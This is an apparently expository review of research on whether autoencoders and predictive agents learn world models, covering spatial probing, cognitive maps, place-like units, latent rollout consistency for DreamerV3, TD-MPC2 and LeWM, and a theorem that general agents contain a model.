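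The predictor and the autoencoder therefore differ both in how many images they receive and in which image they have to produce. A further test in Minecraft suggests that much of the predictor's advantage comes from the number of images. The researchers trained the predictor with one, five and ten past images as input. With one image, the position errors were high in many areas. The fewer images the predictor received, the closer its error distribution came to the autoencoder's. More than 80% of the errors fell below 7.3 units only with ten images.

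An earlier experiment suggests that prediction can help even without a longer history of images. In *Neural networks learn an environment's geometry in latent space*, Gornet and Thomson used a fenced field of 20 by 20 blocks with coloured columns as landmarks. Their predictor received one image and an action, such as a step to the left, and predicted the next image. A linear probe located the agent to within 0.78 blocks on average.

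In a second field with few landmarks, the same kind of predictor could not locate the agent in areas that looked alike, but a version given several past images and actions could. The autoencoder did much worse than the one-image predictor. Both received a single image, so the predictor could not have had more information about where the agent was standing. Training on prediction therefore probably made the position easier to decode with a linear probe. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the predictor also received the action.

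Gornet and Thomson also read out positions from the predictor's code before and after it took the action "move forward" into account, and the positions shifted forward. The network had received only images and arbitrary labels for the four actions, so it had learned from the images what each action does.

The image a network is trained to produce can also affect how its codes are arranged. *Organization of a Latent Space structure in VAE/GAN trained by navigation data* (2021) describes a network that combines a VAE with an adversarial image generator. Given a view from a maze, the network learned to produce the view a fixed number of steps later. Distances between codes reflected distances between these later images. Two views that look different can therefore have similar codes if they soon lead to similar views. This is useful for a map because nearby places often lead to the same places.

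### When sequences determine a map

Prediction also has limits, because different environments can produce the same observations. Suppose an agent keeps walking clockwise around the ring of five rooms. It sees red, green, red, blue, yellow, and then the same colours again. An endless straight corridor whose rooms repeat these colours in the same order would produce the same sequence. A network could predict the colours perfectly in either environment with a code that returns to its starting value after five rooms, or with one that assigns a new value to every room.

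Gornet proves that, under certain conditions, if an environment and a network's internal space produce the same unique sequences of observations, then one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing. The result therefore concerns which places connect to which, and does not establish whether distances are correct.

The theorem also requires the same loops of observations to close in both spaces. Going through five rooms returns the agent to its starting point in the ring but not in the endless corridor, so this condition supplies the fact that distinguishes the two. A real agent might learn this fact by leaving a mark in a room and finding it again. A designer could also limit the number of codes, because an endless corridor would eventually use them all up while a ring needs only five.

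### Maps of rooms with only four observations

In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) use a limited set of codes to map rooms with severe aliasing, where many positions produce the same observation. One room has 15 by 20 positions but only four different observations, and a 4 by 4 patch appears twice. A single observation supplies at most 2 bits, but specifying one of 300 positions takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The network has to get the rest from the history of observations and actions.

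Their network is a transformer with a discrete bottleneck. It predicts the next observation instead of rebuilding its input, so it is not an autoencoder, but its bottleneck comes from a type of autoencoder whose codes are entries in a learned dictionary. It works in three steps.

1. A transformer reads the observations and actions so far and produces a list of numbers for the present moment.
2. The network replaces this list with the closest of 1,000 entries in its dictionary. The number of that entry is the code.
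3. A small network predicts the next observation from the dictionary entry and the agent's next action.

The transformer produces the code before it receives the next action, so the code has to be useful for any action. After training the transformer on random walks, the researchers count how often each action leads from one code to another and discard the rare transitions. The result is a graph whose nodes represent places and whose links represent actions. A separate search program can then find the shortest path between two places.

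Predicting one observation ahead is not enough to produce a correct map. Suppose two red squares each have a green square to the right and blue squares on the other three sides. Beyond the green square is a yellow square in the first case and another red square in the second. Any one move gives the same result from both red squares, so the network can give them the same code and still predict equally well. The map would then join two separate parts of the room.

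Dedieu and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the next three observations, given the three actions. Moving two steps right leads to yellow from one red square and to red from the other, so the network needs a different code for each square. In another version, the network predicts the next code as well as the next observation.

The resulting maps nearly matched the true layout, and the network predicted observations almost perfectly. An ordinary transformer without the bottleneck also predicted them almost perfectly, but it had no map to search. To plan a journey, it had to try sequences of actions and predict what it would see. With four actions, there are about a million sequences of 10 steps and a trillion of 20, whereas a map of the whole room has only 300 places and at most 1,200 moves to consider. The transformer also could not tell when it had reached the destination,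 because many other squares looked the same.

This is stronger evidence of a usable map than a probe score, because the researchers can build the graph without the true positions and test it by planning. The method also addresses the weakness of the taxi models, which often treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places. A shared set of codes makes the network more likely to merge such routes, although 1,000 codes are more than the room requires. In practice, the researchers use several bottlenecks side by side and group similar combinations of codes after training, so the final map is partly a result of that grouping.

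Models other than transformers can also do this kind of task. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* describes a probabilistic model with several hidden states, or clones, for each observation. From a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model perfectly recovered the layout of a room with 48 locations and four colours. Both this model and the transformer use a record of actions and can assign different internal states to places that look the same.

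### Units that respond to places

Neuroscientists study maps of this kind in the hippocampus, a brain region containing neurons called place cells. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, known as the cell's place field. Units in artificial networks can behave similarly, but this alone does not prove that a network has learned a map.

*Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) shows how much such behaviour can depend on the loss. It compares dense autoencoders with sparse ones, whose loss has an added term that discourages units from being active together and makes them contribute equally. Many units in the dense autoencoders were active almost everywhere, while most units in the sparse ones responded to one or two small areas.

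Dense units can still encode position. In a corridor 10 metres long, a single unit whose activity equals the trolley's position is active almost everywhere, yet it locates the trolley exactly. Ten units that each respond to a different metre look far more like place cells, but they locate the trolley only to the nearest metre. They also lose the distances between places, because moving to the next metre or to the far end switches one unit off and another on. If the units' fields overlap, distance in the code can increase with distance in the corridor, but only until the fields no longer overlap.

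The Minecraft predictor's units had overlapping fields, each covering about 10% of the environment on average. The researchers simplified the code to record only whether each of 128 units was strongly active, then counted how many units differed between two places. This count had 0.542 bits of mutual information with physical distance, compared with 0.627 bits for the full code. When they moved the trees in the forest, the fields stayed largely in place.

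Place-like units can also form without training a network to predict. In *Time Makes Space*, a simulated agent explores a room and receives signals that vary smoothly but only weakly with its location. A recurrent autoencoder, which carries information from one moment to the next, receives sequences of these signals with parts hidden and noise added, and is trained to reconstruct the complete, clean signals. Most of a random sample of 40 units developed clear place-like activity. This supports the view that an autoencoder can benefit from past signals when reconstructing the current one, without predicting the next. However, place-like units do not by themselves establish how accurately the code locates the agent.

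### A maze in which paths and distances disagree

Two corners of a maze can be a metre apart in a straight line while the path between them is 10 metres long, and a map for navigation might reflect either distance. In *Testing geometric representation hypotheses from simulated place cell recordings*, Niederhauser, Lester and colleagues (2022) asked which distance an autoencoder's code would reflect. They used simulated activity from 100 place cells in a maze that experimenters can rearrange.

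The maze is a 7 by 7 grid of tiles with gates between them. The researchers used 25 layouts that differed in shape, but in each one a home tile led to a central tile, from which paths led to three goals. They created two versions of the place cells. In the straight-line version, each cell responded to a fixed spot on the platform, whatever the layout. In the path version, each cell kept its relative position along one of the paths, so its spot moved when the maze changed. The cell also responded only when the animal was on the tile containing that spot or on a directly connected tile.

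To compare places across layouts, the researchers defined a path distance in which every path from the central tile has length 1. The halfway points of two different paths are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 apart. The halfway point of the path to goal 2 is at distance 0 from the halfway point of the same path in another layout, even if the two points are on opposite sides of the platform.

They trained one autoencoder, with a code of three numbers, on each version. Distances between codes correlated better with straight-line distance for the straight-line cells and with path distance for the path cells. The code therefore followed whichever distance the simulated cells already represented. Principal component analysis of the same activity gave fairly low correlations with both distances and did not clearly separate the two versions.

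This result resembles the one for tables of distances between cities. A place cell's firing rate depends on the animal's distance from the centre of its field, so the activity of 100 cells is similar to a row of 100 distances. The input already contained the layout of the space, and the autoencoder reduced the input to a few numbers while roughly preserving that layout. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reveal a map in neural recordings, but not that it can build one from raw sensations. Even the first claim is based on simulated cells, and the simulation leaves out effects such as place cells changing their preferred locations.

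Niederhauser and colleagues also tried UMAP, a method that arranges data so that neighbours stay close. Without noise, its distances matched better than the autoencoder's. With noise, UMAP no longer distinguished the two distances for the straight-line cells, but the autoencoder still did.

### Games and separate objects

Video games let researchers probe for more than position. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read variables such as the positions of players and balls from the console's memory and used them as labels for linear probes on 22 games. On average, probes scored lower on a VAE's code than on the code of an encoder trained to match parts of successive frames. The result is old and the networks were small, but it fits the calculation that a VAE can reach its lowest loss by leaving out a small ball.

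Object-centred autoencoders, a later approach to such scenes, divide the code into slots, decode each slot separately and combine the results into one picture. Ideally, each slot describes one object. A slot for the ball would make the ball easier to find in the code, but training can still reward encoding it only weakly.

Slots also complicate probing. Swapping the contents of two slots usually leaves the picture unchanged, so the reconstruction loss does not determine which slot holds which object. Suppose a scene contains a trolley at p and a box at q, which vary independently with equal variance, and the code is (p, q) for half the pictures and (q, p) for the rest. The best linear probe for p averages the two entries, apart from a constant, and reaches an R² of only 0.5, even though the code contains both positions exactly. Researchers therefore have to match slots to objects before interpreting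 the score.

### Filling in pixels or predicting codes in video

A masked autoencoder trains on images or videos with many patches hidden and must reconstruct the missing pixels. Because a video patch spans several frames, the network can reduce its loss by learning how things move. Another approach also hides patches, but the network predicts their codes instead of their pixels. A second encoder computes the correct codes from the full video.

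Masked autoencoders and networks that predict codes handle unpredictable detail differently. If a hidden patch contains rustling leaves, a masked autoencoder has to predict every pixel, and its best prediction under squared error is a blurred average. A network that predicts codes can learn codes that omit the exact position of each leaf. Those codes could also omit something important, and without further precautions the network could give every video the same code.

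*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used a test from infant psychology to compare networks that predict codes with networks that predict pixels. The test uses pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or vanishes. A network passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. The networks that predicted codes scored well above chance, while those that predicted pixels scored closer to chance.

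This is good evidence that predicting codes produces a more useful signal of surprise, but weaker evidence that the pixel network's code lacks the ball. In the earlier example of a small ball under flickering lights, a missing ball adds only 4 to the squared error, while the error from the flicker varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of about 14.5. This variation could easily hide the ball's disappearance even if the code recorded the ball correctly. A probe on the code would test more directly whether it records the ball.

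### What probing cannot show

A probe can find only variables that researchers have labeled, so it misses anything else the code represents. In the two identical rooms, the same code would seem nearly useless if researchers probed only for position in the building, but perfect if they probed only for position in the room.

The choice of test images can also produce a misleadingly high score. Suppose a camera moves 1 centimetre between frames, and researchers randomly split the frames into a large training set for the probe and a smaller test set. Nearly every test image then has a close neighbour in the training set. A probe that memorised the training images could copy the position of the most similar one and be wrong by only a centimetre or so, without having learned anything about the layout. Testing on a part of the building left out of training is harder, as it was for the countries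 left out in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment.

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe reads more easily in an autoencoder than in a language model, because the decoder can turn an altered code into a picture. If a probe finds the trolley at 2 metres, researchers can change the code until the probe gives 3 metres and check whether the decoder draws the trolley there. Suppose the code contains the position twice, as (p, p), but the decoder uses only the second entry. A probe that reads the first entry would score 1, but changing that entry would not change the picture.

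## Evidence from agents that predict with a learned code

Here a world model means a simulator that responds to actions. An autoencoder can become part of one when a second network predicts how the autoencoder's code will change after an action. Researchers build such predictors mainly for agents that learn to earn a reward, a score the environment gives for doing a task well. The evidence concerns how well the code serves as the basis for a simulator.

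### A VAE, a predictor and a controller

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split the work of a car-racing agent among three networks. The agent sees a randomly generated track from above and earns reward for covering it quickly.

1. A VAE encodes each frame as 32 numbers.
2. A recurrent network receives the code and the action and predicts the next code. It carries a hidden state of 256 numbers from one step to the next. Its prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent more than one possible future.
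3. A controller multiplies the code and the hidden state by weights and adds up the results to set the steering, accelerator and brake. It has only 3 × (32 + 256 + 1) = 867 weights.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. They first made 10,000 recordings of an agent acting at random. The VAE learned to reconstruct frames from these recordings, and the recurrent network then learned to predict the VAE's codes. Neither network received the reward. An evolutionary search then tried many sets of controller weights, repeatedly using the best ones to generate new sets.

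| What the controller receives | Average score over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| VAE code | 632 ± 251 |
| VAE code, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| VAE code and the predictor's hidden state | 906 ± 21 |

A score of 900 counts as solving the task. With the code alone, the car stayed on the track most of the time but wobbled and missed sharp corners. The extra layer raised the score by 156 points without giving the controller any new information, so the code must have contained useful information that a linear controller couldn't extract. Random noise in the code may also have contributed to the wobble. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) used a similar VAE for the same game and got better results by giving the controller the mean of each code instead of a random draw.

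The jump to 906 could have come from learning to predict, or from the hidden state working as a memory. The code of a single frame lacks the car's velocity, just as a single picture of the trolley lacks the trolley's. A blog post, also titled *world models*, separated the two explanations by repeating the experiment with a recurrent network that kept its random initial weights. The agent scored 870 ± 120 with the untrained network and 860 ± 120 with a trained one.

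An untrained memory can help a controller work out a trolley's speed. Suppose a hidden state halves at every step and then adds the trolley's new position. If the trolley has been rolling at a steady speed v for a long time and is now at p, the hidden state is 2p − 2v. A linear controller that receives p and the hidden state can obtain v by subtracting half the hidden state from p.

The comparison with the VAE code alone therefore shows that the agent needs information from earlier frames, but not that it needs a trained predictor. The replication searched less thoroughly for controller weights and never reached 900, so training the predictor might still help a better controller. Reconstruction may not be necessary for this game either. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) evolved all three parts together for driving, without training any of them to rebuild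 frames, and did about as well as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent. Similar situations still ended up with similar codes.

### Learning to play inside the predictor

A second experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber depended much more on the predictor. In a scenario from the game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives. The task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of 750 steps. The researchers trained the predictor to output the next code and whether the agent dies. They then trained the controller entirely on predicted codes and moved it to the real game.

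They could also adjust the randomness of the predicted codes with a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the predictor | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller survived almost indefinitely without learning to dodge. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random actions, which lasted 210 steps. In some other runs, the controller found ways of moving that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Extra randomness made such faults harder to exploit, but finding the best amount required testing the controllers in the real game.

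The success at 1.15 is good evidence that a predictor built on a VAE's code can simulate the consequences of actions well enough for an agent to learn a skill from the simulation. The simulation did not need to be accurate. The VAE's reconstructions sometimes had the wrong number of monsters, and the predictor couldn't keep track of the number either.

### Keeping physical variables readable

*Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) uses a similar design to test whether a predictor's hidden state contains the physical variables of the game Flappy Bird. The player guides a bird through gaps between pipes by choosing at each moment whether to flap. Each observation consists of the distances to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. An autoencoder compresses these distances to 8 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next 8 numbers from the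 current ones and the action.

Zahorodnii froze the autoencoder and added a linear probe to the predictor's training:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (squared error of the probe)

The probe reads the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation from the hidden state. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network, because training adjusts the hidden state to reduce the probe's error. With λ = 0, the network learns from prediction only.

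The extra demand improved predictions. The prediction loss fell as λ rose, up to λ = 64, on both the training data and new recordings. A network trained with the probe predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without it. Variables that the probe did not cover also became easier to read from the network.

The results without the probe term give less support to the idea that prediction alone builds a world model. A linear probe recovered the variables no better from the trained predictor than from an untrained one, although a nonlinear probe might have found more. The improvement at λ = 64 relied on true values from the game's records, which an agent with only its sensors would not have.

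Zahorodnii also ran the predictor on its own predictions instead of input from the game. Errors grew more slowly with the probe term while the bird was between pairs of pipes, but not while it was flying through a pair. The autoencoder was already frozen, so its 8 numbers were the same in every comparison. The experiment shows that the same code can support better or worse predictors, depending on how they are trained.

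### Continuous and discrete codes

The form of the code matters too. *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023) compared three autoencoders. One was an ordinary autoencoder, whose code is a list of continuous numbers. Another had a code made of entries from a learned dictionary, and the third had a continuous code in which most numbers were near zero.

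The researchers used three small grid worlds: an empty room, a room divided by a wall with a gap, and a room with a locked door and a key. They trained the autoencoders on a million random steps, froze them, and trained a predictor on each code. They then ran each predictor for 30 steps and compared how often it placed the agent in each state with how often the agent was there in the real environment.

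In the empty room, the ordinary and dictionary codes both gave almost perfect predictions. In the others, the dictionary code did better. With continuous codes, the simulated agent rarely got through the gap in the wall, and the predictors were poor at predicting when the agent would pick up the key or pass through the door. These events are rare in random walks, so getting them wrong adds little to a predictor's average training loss.

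The advantage disappeared when the predictors were large enough. This suggests that the continuous codes also contained the necessary information, but that it was harder for a small network to use.

A further test supports this explanation. Suppose part of a code is the third entry in a dictionary of 64. The predictor can receive either the list of numbers stored in that entry or a list of 63 zeros and a 1, with the 1 in third place. Both lists carry the same information, but predictors that received the zeros and ones were far more accurate. This may be because the second format gives each dictionary entry its own weights in the predictor's first layer, so learning about a rare event, such as picking up the key, interferes less with what the network has learned about common ones.

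The differences therefore come from how the code represents the state, which the reconstruction loss mostly does not determine. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their grid worlds are themselves discrete. The state of a smoothly moving trolley does not divide naturally into separate entries, so a dictionary code might not help as much.

### From separate parts to DreamerV3

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces a line of agents from Ha and Schmidhuber's to the Dreamer series. DreamerV2 adopted discrete codes, and DreamerV3 learned more than 150 environments without manual tuning for each one.

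*VIGOR* (2026) describes DreamerV3, the agent it builds on. A recurrent network maintains the agent's internal state, part of which is a discrete code drawn at random. A decoder rebuilds the observation from this state, and other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Other loss terms pull the predicted and encoded codes towards each other. The controller learns from imagined sequences of codes, much as in the Doom experiment.

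DreamerV3 is an autoencoder with several additions. Its code is trained for prediction and reward as well as reconstruction. The code also depends on earlier frames, so it can contain velocities. If DreamerV3 does have an accurate simulator, reconstruction alone can't explain it.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

High reward is weak evidence of an accurate simulator, as the untrained memory in the racing game shows. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore define faithfulness to the environment independently of any task. Let r(s) be the code the agent ends up with when the environment is in state s, f the true dynamics and f̂ the learned predictor. The predictor and its code are faithful if they meet two conditions.

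1. Different states always have different codes, so the code loses nothing about the state.
2. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a. Predicting the next code gives the same result as letting the environment take its step and encoding what happens.

Suppose a trolley at position p with velocity v moves to p + v in one step, and a push a changes its velocity to v + a. If the code is (2p, v), a faithful predictor adds twice the second entry to the first and adds a to the second. From p = 3, v = 1 and a push of 2, the predictor takes (6, 1) to (8, 3). The trolley moves to position 4 with velocity 3, which also has the code (8, 3).

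Both conditions are necessary. A constant code meets the second but not the first, while a perfect code with a bad predictor meets only the first. But a faithful model does not have to preserve distances. For example, the code (p³, v) distorts them but still meets both conditions if the predictor takes the cube root of the first entry, adds the velocity and cubes the result.

To test the second condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start from the code at the beginning of an episode, feed in the recorded actions and let the model predict H steps without seeing another observation. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the R² between the predicted codes and the codes computed from what really happened. They weight each entry of the code by its variance, which simplifies to

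LRC(H) = 1 − (total squared error of the predicted codes) / (total squared deviation of the true codes from their mean)

A faithful model scores 100% at every H. Because of the weighting, an entry with a large variance can dominate the score. If two entries have variances of 100 and 1, a model that predicts the first perfectly but always predicts the average for the second still scores 1 − 1/101, or about 99%. Scores from agents with differently scaled codes are therefore not strictly comparable.

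In a preliminary experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that LRC, probe scores and reward don't always fall together. They planned actions for a simple control task using the true simulator with deliberately added errors. When they added noise to the dynamics, the code remained perfectly readable, but LRC and reward both fell. When they added noise to the encoder and kept the dynamics exact, LRC collapsed because a small error in the starting code grew over the rollout, but probe scores stayed high and reward could too. Either the code or the predictor can therefore cause a low LRC, and the agent may still perform well.

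### Three agents on simple tasks

The studies tested three kinds of agent. DreamerV3 learns from reward and is the only one that reconstructs its input, so only its results are direct evidence about networks that reconstruct. TD-MPC2 also learns from reward but has no decoder, and it trains its encoder partly by predicting the next code. LeWM uses neither a decoder nor a reward. It learns to predict codes while keeping their distribution close to a Gaussian, as LeJEPA does, and a separate search program uses its predictions to find actions that lead to a goal.

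The researchers chose tasks that are easy to describe. A pendulum has to swing upright, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and in CartPole a cart on a rail has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. For each task, they trained four copies of each agent on the true state, including velocities, and four on images, using different random starting weights for each copy. They then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

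| Agent | Reconstructs its input | CartPole LRC after 10 steps, from states | CartPole LRC after 10 steps, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | No | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | No | 100.0% | 96.7% |

All three predict well from states, so they can learn how the cart and pole move. Most of the difficulty comes from working out the state from images. On these figures, DreamerV3 does much better than TD-MPC2 but much worse than LeWM, so reconstruction is not the only way to get a predictable code.

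DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even where their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows shortcuts that work only for the task, or that the parts of the agent that choose and evaluate actions make up for the predictor's errors. These agents also receive a new image at every step, so they can correct a prediction error before it grows.

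By contrast, LeWM predicted well from images but controlled CartPole poorly. Its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7%, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when given states instead of images. It has no trained controller to compensate for errors, and swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so good predictions over 10 steps are not enough to plan the whole movement.

The test data may have favoured LeWM. Half of LeWM's training recordings came from the same kind of random actions as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on experience from their own increasingly skilled behaviour. A skilled agent rarely sees the pole swing wildly, so it may predict that motion badly.

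### Velocities and scrambled states

The researchers trained nonlinear probes to read positions and velocities from the codes. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%, with little difference between agents trained on states and those trained on images. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were considerably larger for agents trained on images.

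On CartPole, they then trained new agents that received the true velocities along with the images. During the test, the agents received only the starting velocities, so the predictor had to infer how these changed. TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%. For these two agents, the lack of velocities accounts for much of the trouble with images.

Adding velocity did not help DreamerV3. The paper reports no effect, but its table shows LRC falling from 63.8% to 37.9%. One suggested cause is that the part of DreamerV3 that encodes observations receives the velocity while the part that predicts without them does not, so the two may no longer match. Adding velocity is therefore a poor test of whether the reconstructing agent lacks velocities.

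More accurate velocities did not reliably increase rewards either. TD-MPC2's hardly changed, LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178, and DreamerV3's fell.

A second intervention removed images and scrambled the five numbers that describe the CartPole state. Each layer replaces the numbers with weighted sums of them, using fixed weights, and between layers every negative number is divided by five. For example, with two variables, a first layer might turn p = 1 and v = 3 into p + v = 4 and p − v = −2, and the division then changes −2 to −0.4. Every step is reversible, so the scrambled numbers still determine the state exactly.

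LeWM's LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers increased, and it solved the task only with zero or one layer. One layer skews the state linearly without shrinking it. With two layers the distortion becomes nonlinear, which was enough to make LeWM fail. All the information was still present, so the failure lies in what LeWM learned from it in training.

The code changed only slightly between one layer, where LeWM succeeded, and two, where it failed. The probe's error for positions rose from about 0.5% to just over 1.5%. A code can therefore score very well on a probe for positions and still be too inaccurate for simulation, because the predictor builds each step on the errors of the previous one.

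Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such agents fail. They tested only three agents on three simple tasks without randomness, and leave open whether the results hold in environments with chance events or many more variables.

### Whether reconstruction helps

An independent test confirms the weakness of TD-MPC2, an agent without a decoder. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained 35 copies of it on a pendulum under seven settings. They compared the agent's rollouts with several baselines, including one that finds the most similar recorded observation and repeats what followed. On their scale, 1 is a perfect path and 0 is as bad as predicting that nothing moves.

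After 10 steps, TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 in the standard setting, compared with 0.28 for the best baseline, and it reliably beat the baselines in six of the seven settings. After 25 steps, its score was about 0, and in all seven settings it failed to reliably beat a prediction that the pendulum would stay still. TD-MPC2 had therefore learned more than a table of remembered paths, but not enough to predict the pendulum's motion over 25 steps.

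Francisco and colleagues also altered part of the code and compared the resulting change in the prediction with the change in a true simulator. After 10 steps, the average error in every setting was larger than the error from predicting no change. They translated codes into observations with a linear map, so they may have missed dynamics that the code represents nonlinearly. They suggest that the lack of a decoder could explain the errors, but they did not test an agent that has one.

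The best result for reconstruction comes from a follow-up by the group behind the faithfulness definition. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three agents with the group's own decoder-free method on images from the three tasks. It measured LRC one second ahead. To guard against codes that are easy to predict because they contain little information, it also measured how often the predicted code was closer to the correct future than to any of 512 wrong ones. Finally, it measured how well the codes from separate training runs matched after the best linear alignment.

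| Agent | LRC after 1 second | Picks the correct future | Match between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 43.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 87.5% |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 1.7% | 99.5% |
| world2vec (better version) | 97.7% | 70.7% | 95.5% |

Among the three existing agents, the one that reconstructs now predicts best by a wide margin. LeWM dropped from 96.7% to 0, but the earlier figure covers 10 steps on CartPole, while this one covers a full second, averaged over the three tasks. LeWM also no longer learned from an expert's recordings on the pendulum and CartPole. Its ranking evidently depends on how far ahead it predicts and how it is trained.

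DreamerV3 also had by far the lowest match between training runs. Two separately trained copies can therefore reconstruct and predict while arranging their codes very differently. This is expected, because many arrangements of a code allow reconstruction.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the decoder. DreamerV3 differs from the other agents in its size, memory and discrete code, as well as in reconstructing its input. The success of world2vec points to the predictor's training as a different cause. Its predictor is trained on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps and predicts how fast the code is changing. Similar networks trained to predict a single step reached an LRC of only 37% to 51%. Part of world2vec's lead over DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may also come from training on the same kind of random behaviour used in the test.

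Even so, its better version earned a reward of only 232 on CartPole, where DreamerV3 earned 899.

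## How much a learned model must capture to count as a world model

People use at least six standards for what counts as a world model, ranging from containing information about the state to succeeding on new problems. The choice of standard can change how models rank. World2vec would rank above DreamerV3 on the accuracy of its predictions, but DreamerV3 might rank higher on what an agent achieves with the model. The standards are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. For example, the code (p³, v) distorts distances but still allows perfect predictions.

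### A state that a probe can read

The lowest bar requires that a probe can read the state from the code. Gurnee and Tegmark relied on it in their study of cities. It would also satisfy Zhu's broad definition, which allows a model to capture an environment's state without its dynamics. Zhu argues that a model has to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. The higher bars also require meeting the lowest one in some form, because a system can't plan with a position that its code doesn't contain.

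Raw pixels pass a probe test if the probe is a deep network, but a list of pixel values is not a learned model of a room. The test can also reject a good model, as when a linear probe for longitude scores poorly on a code that holds each place's exact 3D position on the globe.

Long before large language models, researchers extracted maps from word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan, for example, extracted a map from newspapers. Such results can support two opposite arguments. If a readable map is a world model, then even a simple factorisation of a table of word counts has one. Alternatively, one can take it as obvious that such a factorisation has no world model, and conclude that a readable map doesn't show that a language model, or anything else, has one.

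The second premise seems safer. LSA produces only similarities between words, so calling its code a world model would tell us little about what it can do. However, the second argument just undermines the use of a readable map, by itself, as evidence of a world model. A researcher could still run the same probe on word vectors and on a network, using the same cities, and report how much the network adds.

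### Relations that match the environment

Gornet and Thomson applied a stricter test in Minecraft by comparing the distances between codes with the distances between the places they represent. Codes that pass can be used to find distances that nobody entered, just as a surveyor who places a town on a map using its distances to three others can then measure its distance to every other town on the map.

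A stored list of distances meets this standard perfectly, although it only records the data. The code (p³, q) allows perfect reconstruction but fails the standard.

The standard must also specify how to measure the distance between codes, because the result depends partly on that choice. In the corridor with the arbitrary codes 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, if we defined the distance between two codes by looking up their true positions in a table, the code distances would match the true distances perfectly. Using the ordinary distance between the numbers prevents this, but it also penalises every distortion that the decoder can undo.

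### Predictions that follow the effects of actions

Craik's organism tried out actions in its head, and many researchers still reserve the term "world model" for models that allow this. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. They explicitly distinguish this from using the term for a representation of the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, whose conditions for faithfulness are similarly demanding, also treat spatial maps as conceptually very different from the models they study.

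The argument for requiring a world model to include an accurate transition function is that an agent can use it to simulate any sequence of actions, and so plan for goals it has never had before. An agent can't do this with a map of positions alone.

But a complete table of transitions for a small grid world would pass this test, even though it is only a record, like the list of distances. An astronomer's model of the solar system would fail because it has no actions. Dropping the requirement for actions would admit the astronomer's model, but also a network that can only predict how a video continues.

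### The theorem that general agents contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent cannot act well without a simulator, although Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model suggests that an agent could. Each goal they give their agent is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. They define the agent's failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

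The proof recovers the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a push moves a trolley forward with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent must push the trolley ten times from the same spot and finish with either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action commits it to one of these two outcomes.

The chance of more than 6 successes is 0.65, so at k = 6 the best agent chooses "more than k". The chance of more than 7 is 0.38, so at k = 7 it chooses "at most k". An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that a push succeeds about 7 times in 10. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state without looking inside the agent.

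Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate is only approximate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability P = 0.7, a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and a goal length of n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. For n = 10,001, it is at most 0.007, and even with a failure rate of 90% it is at most about 0.02. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

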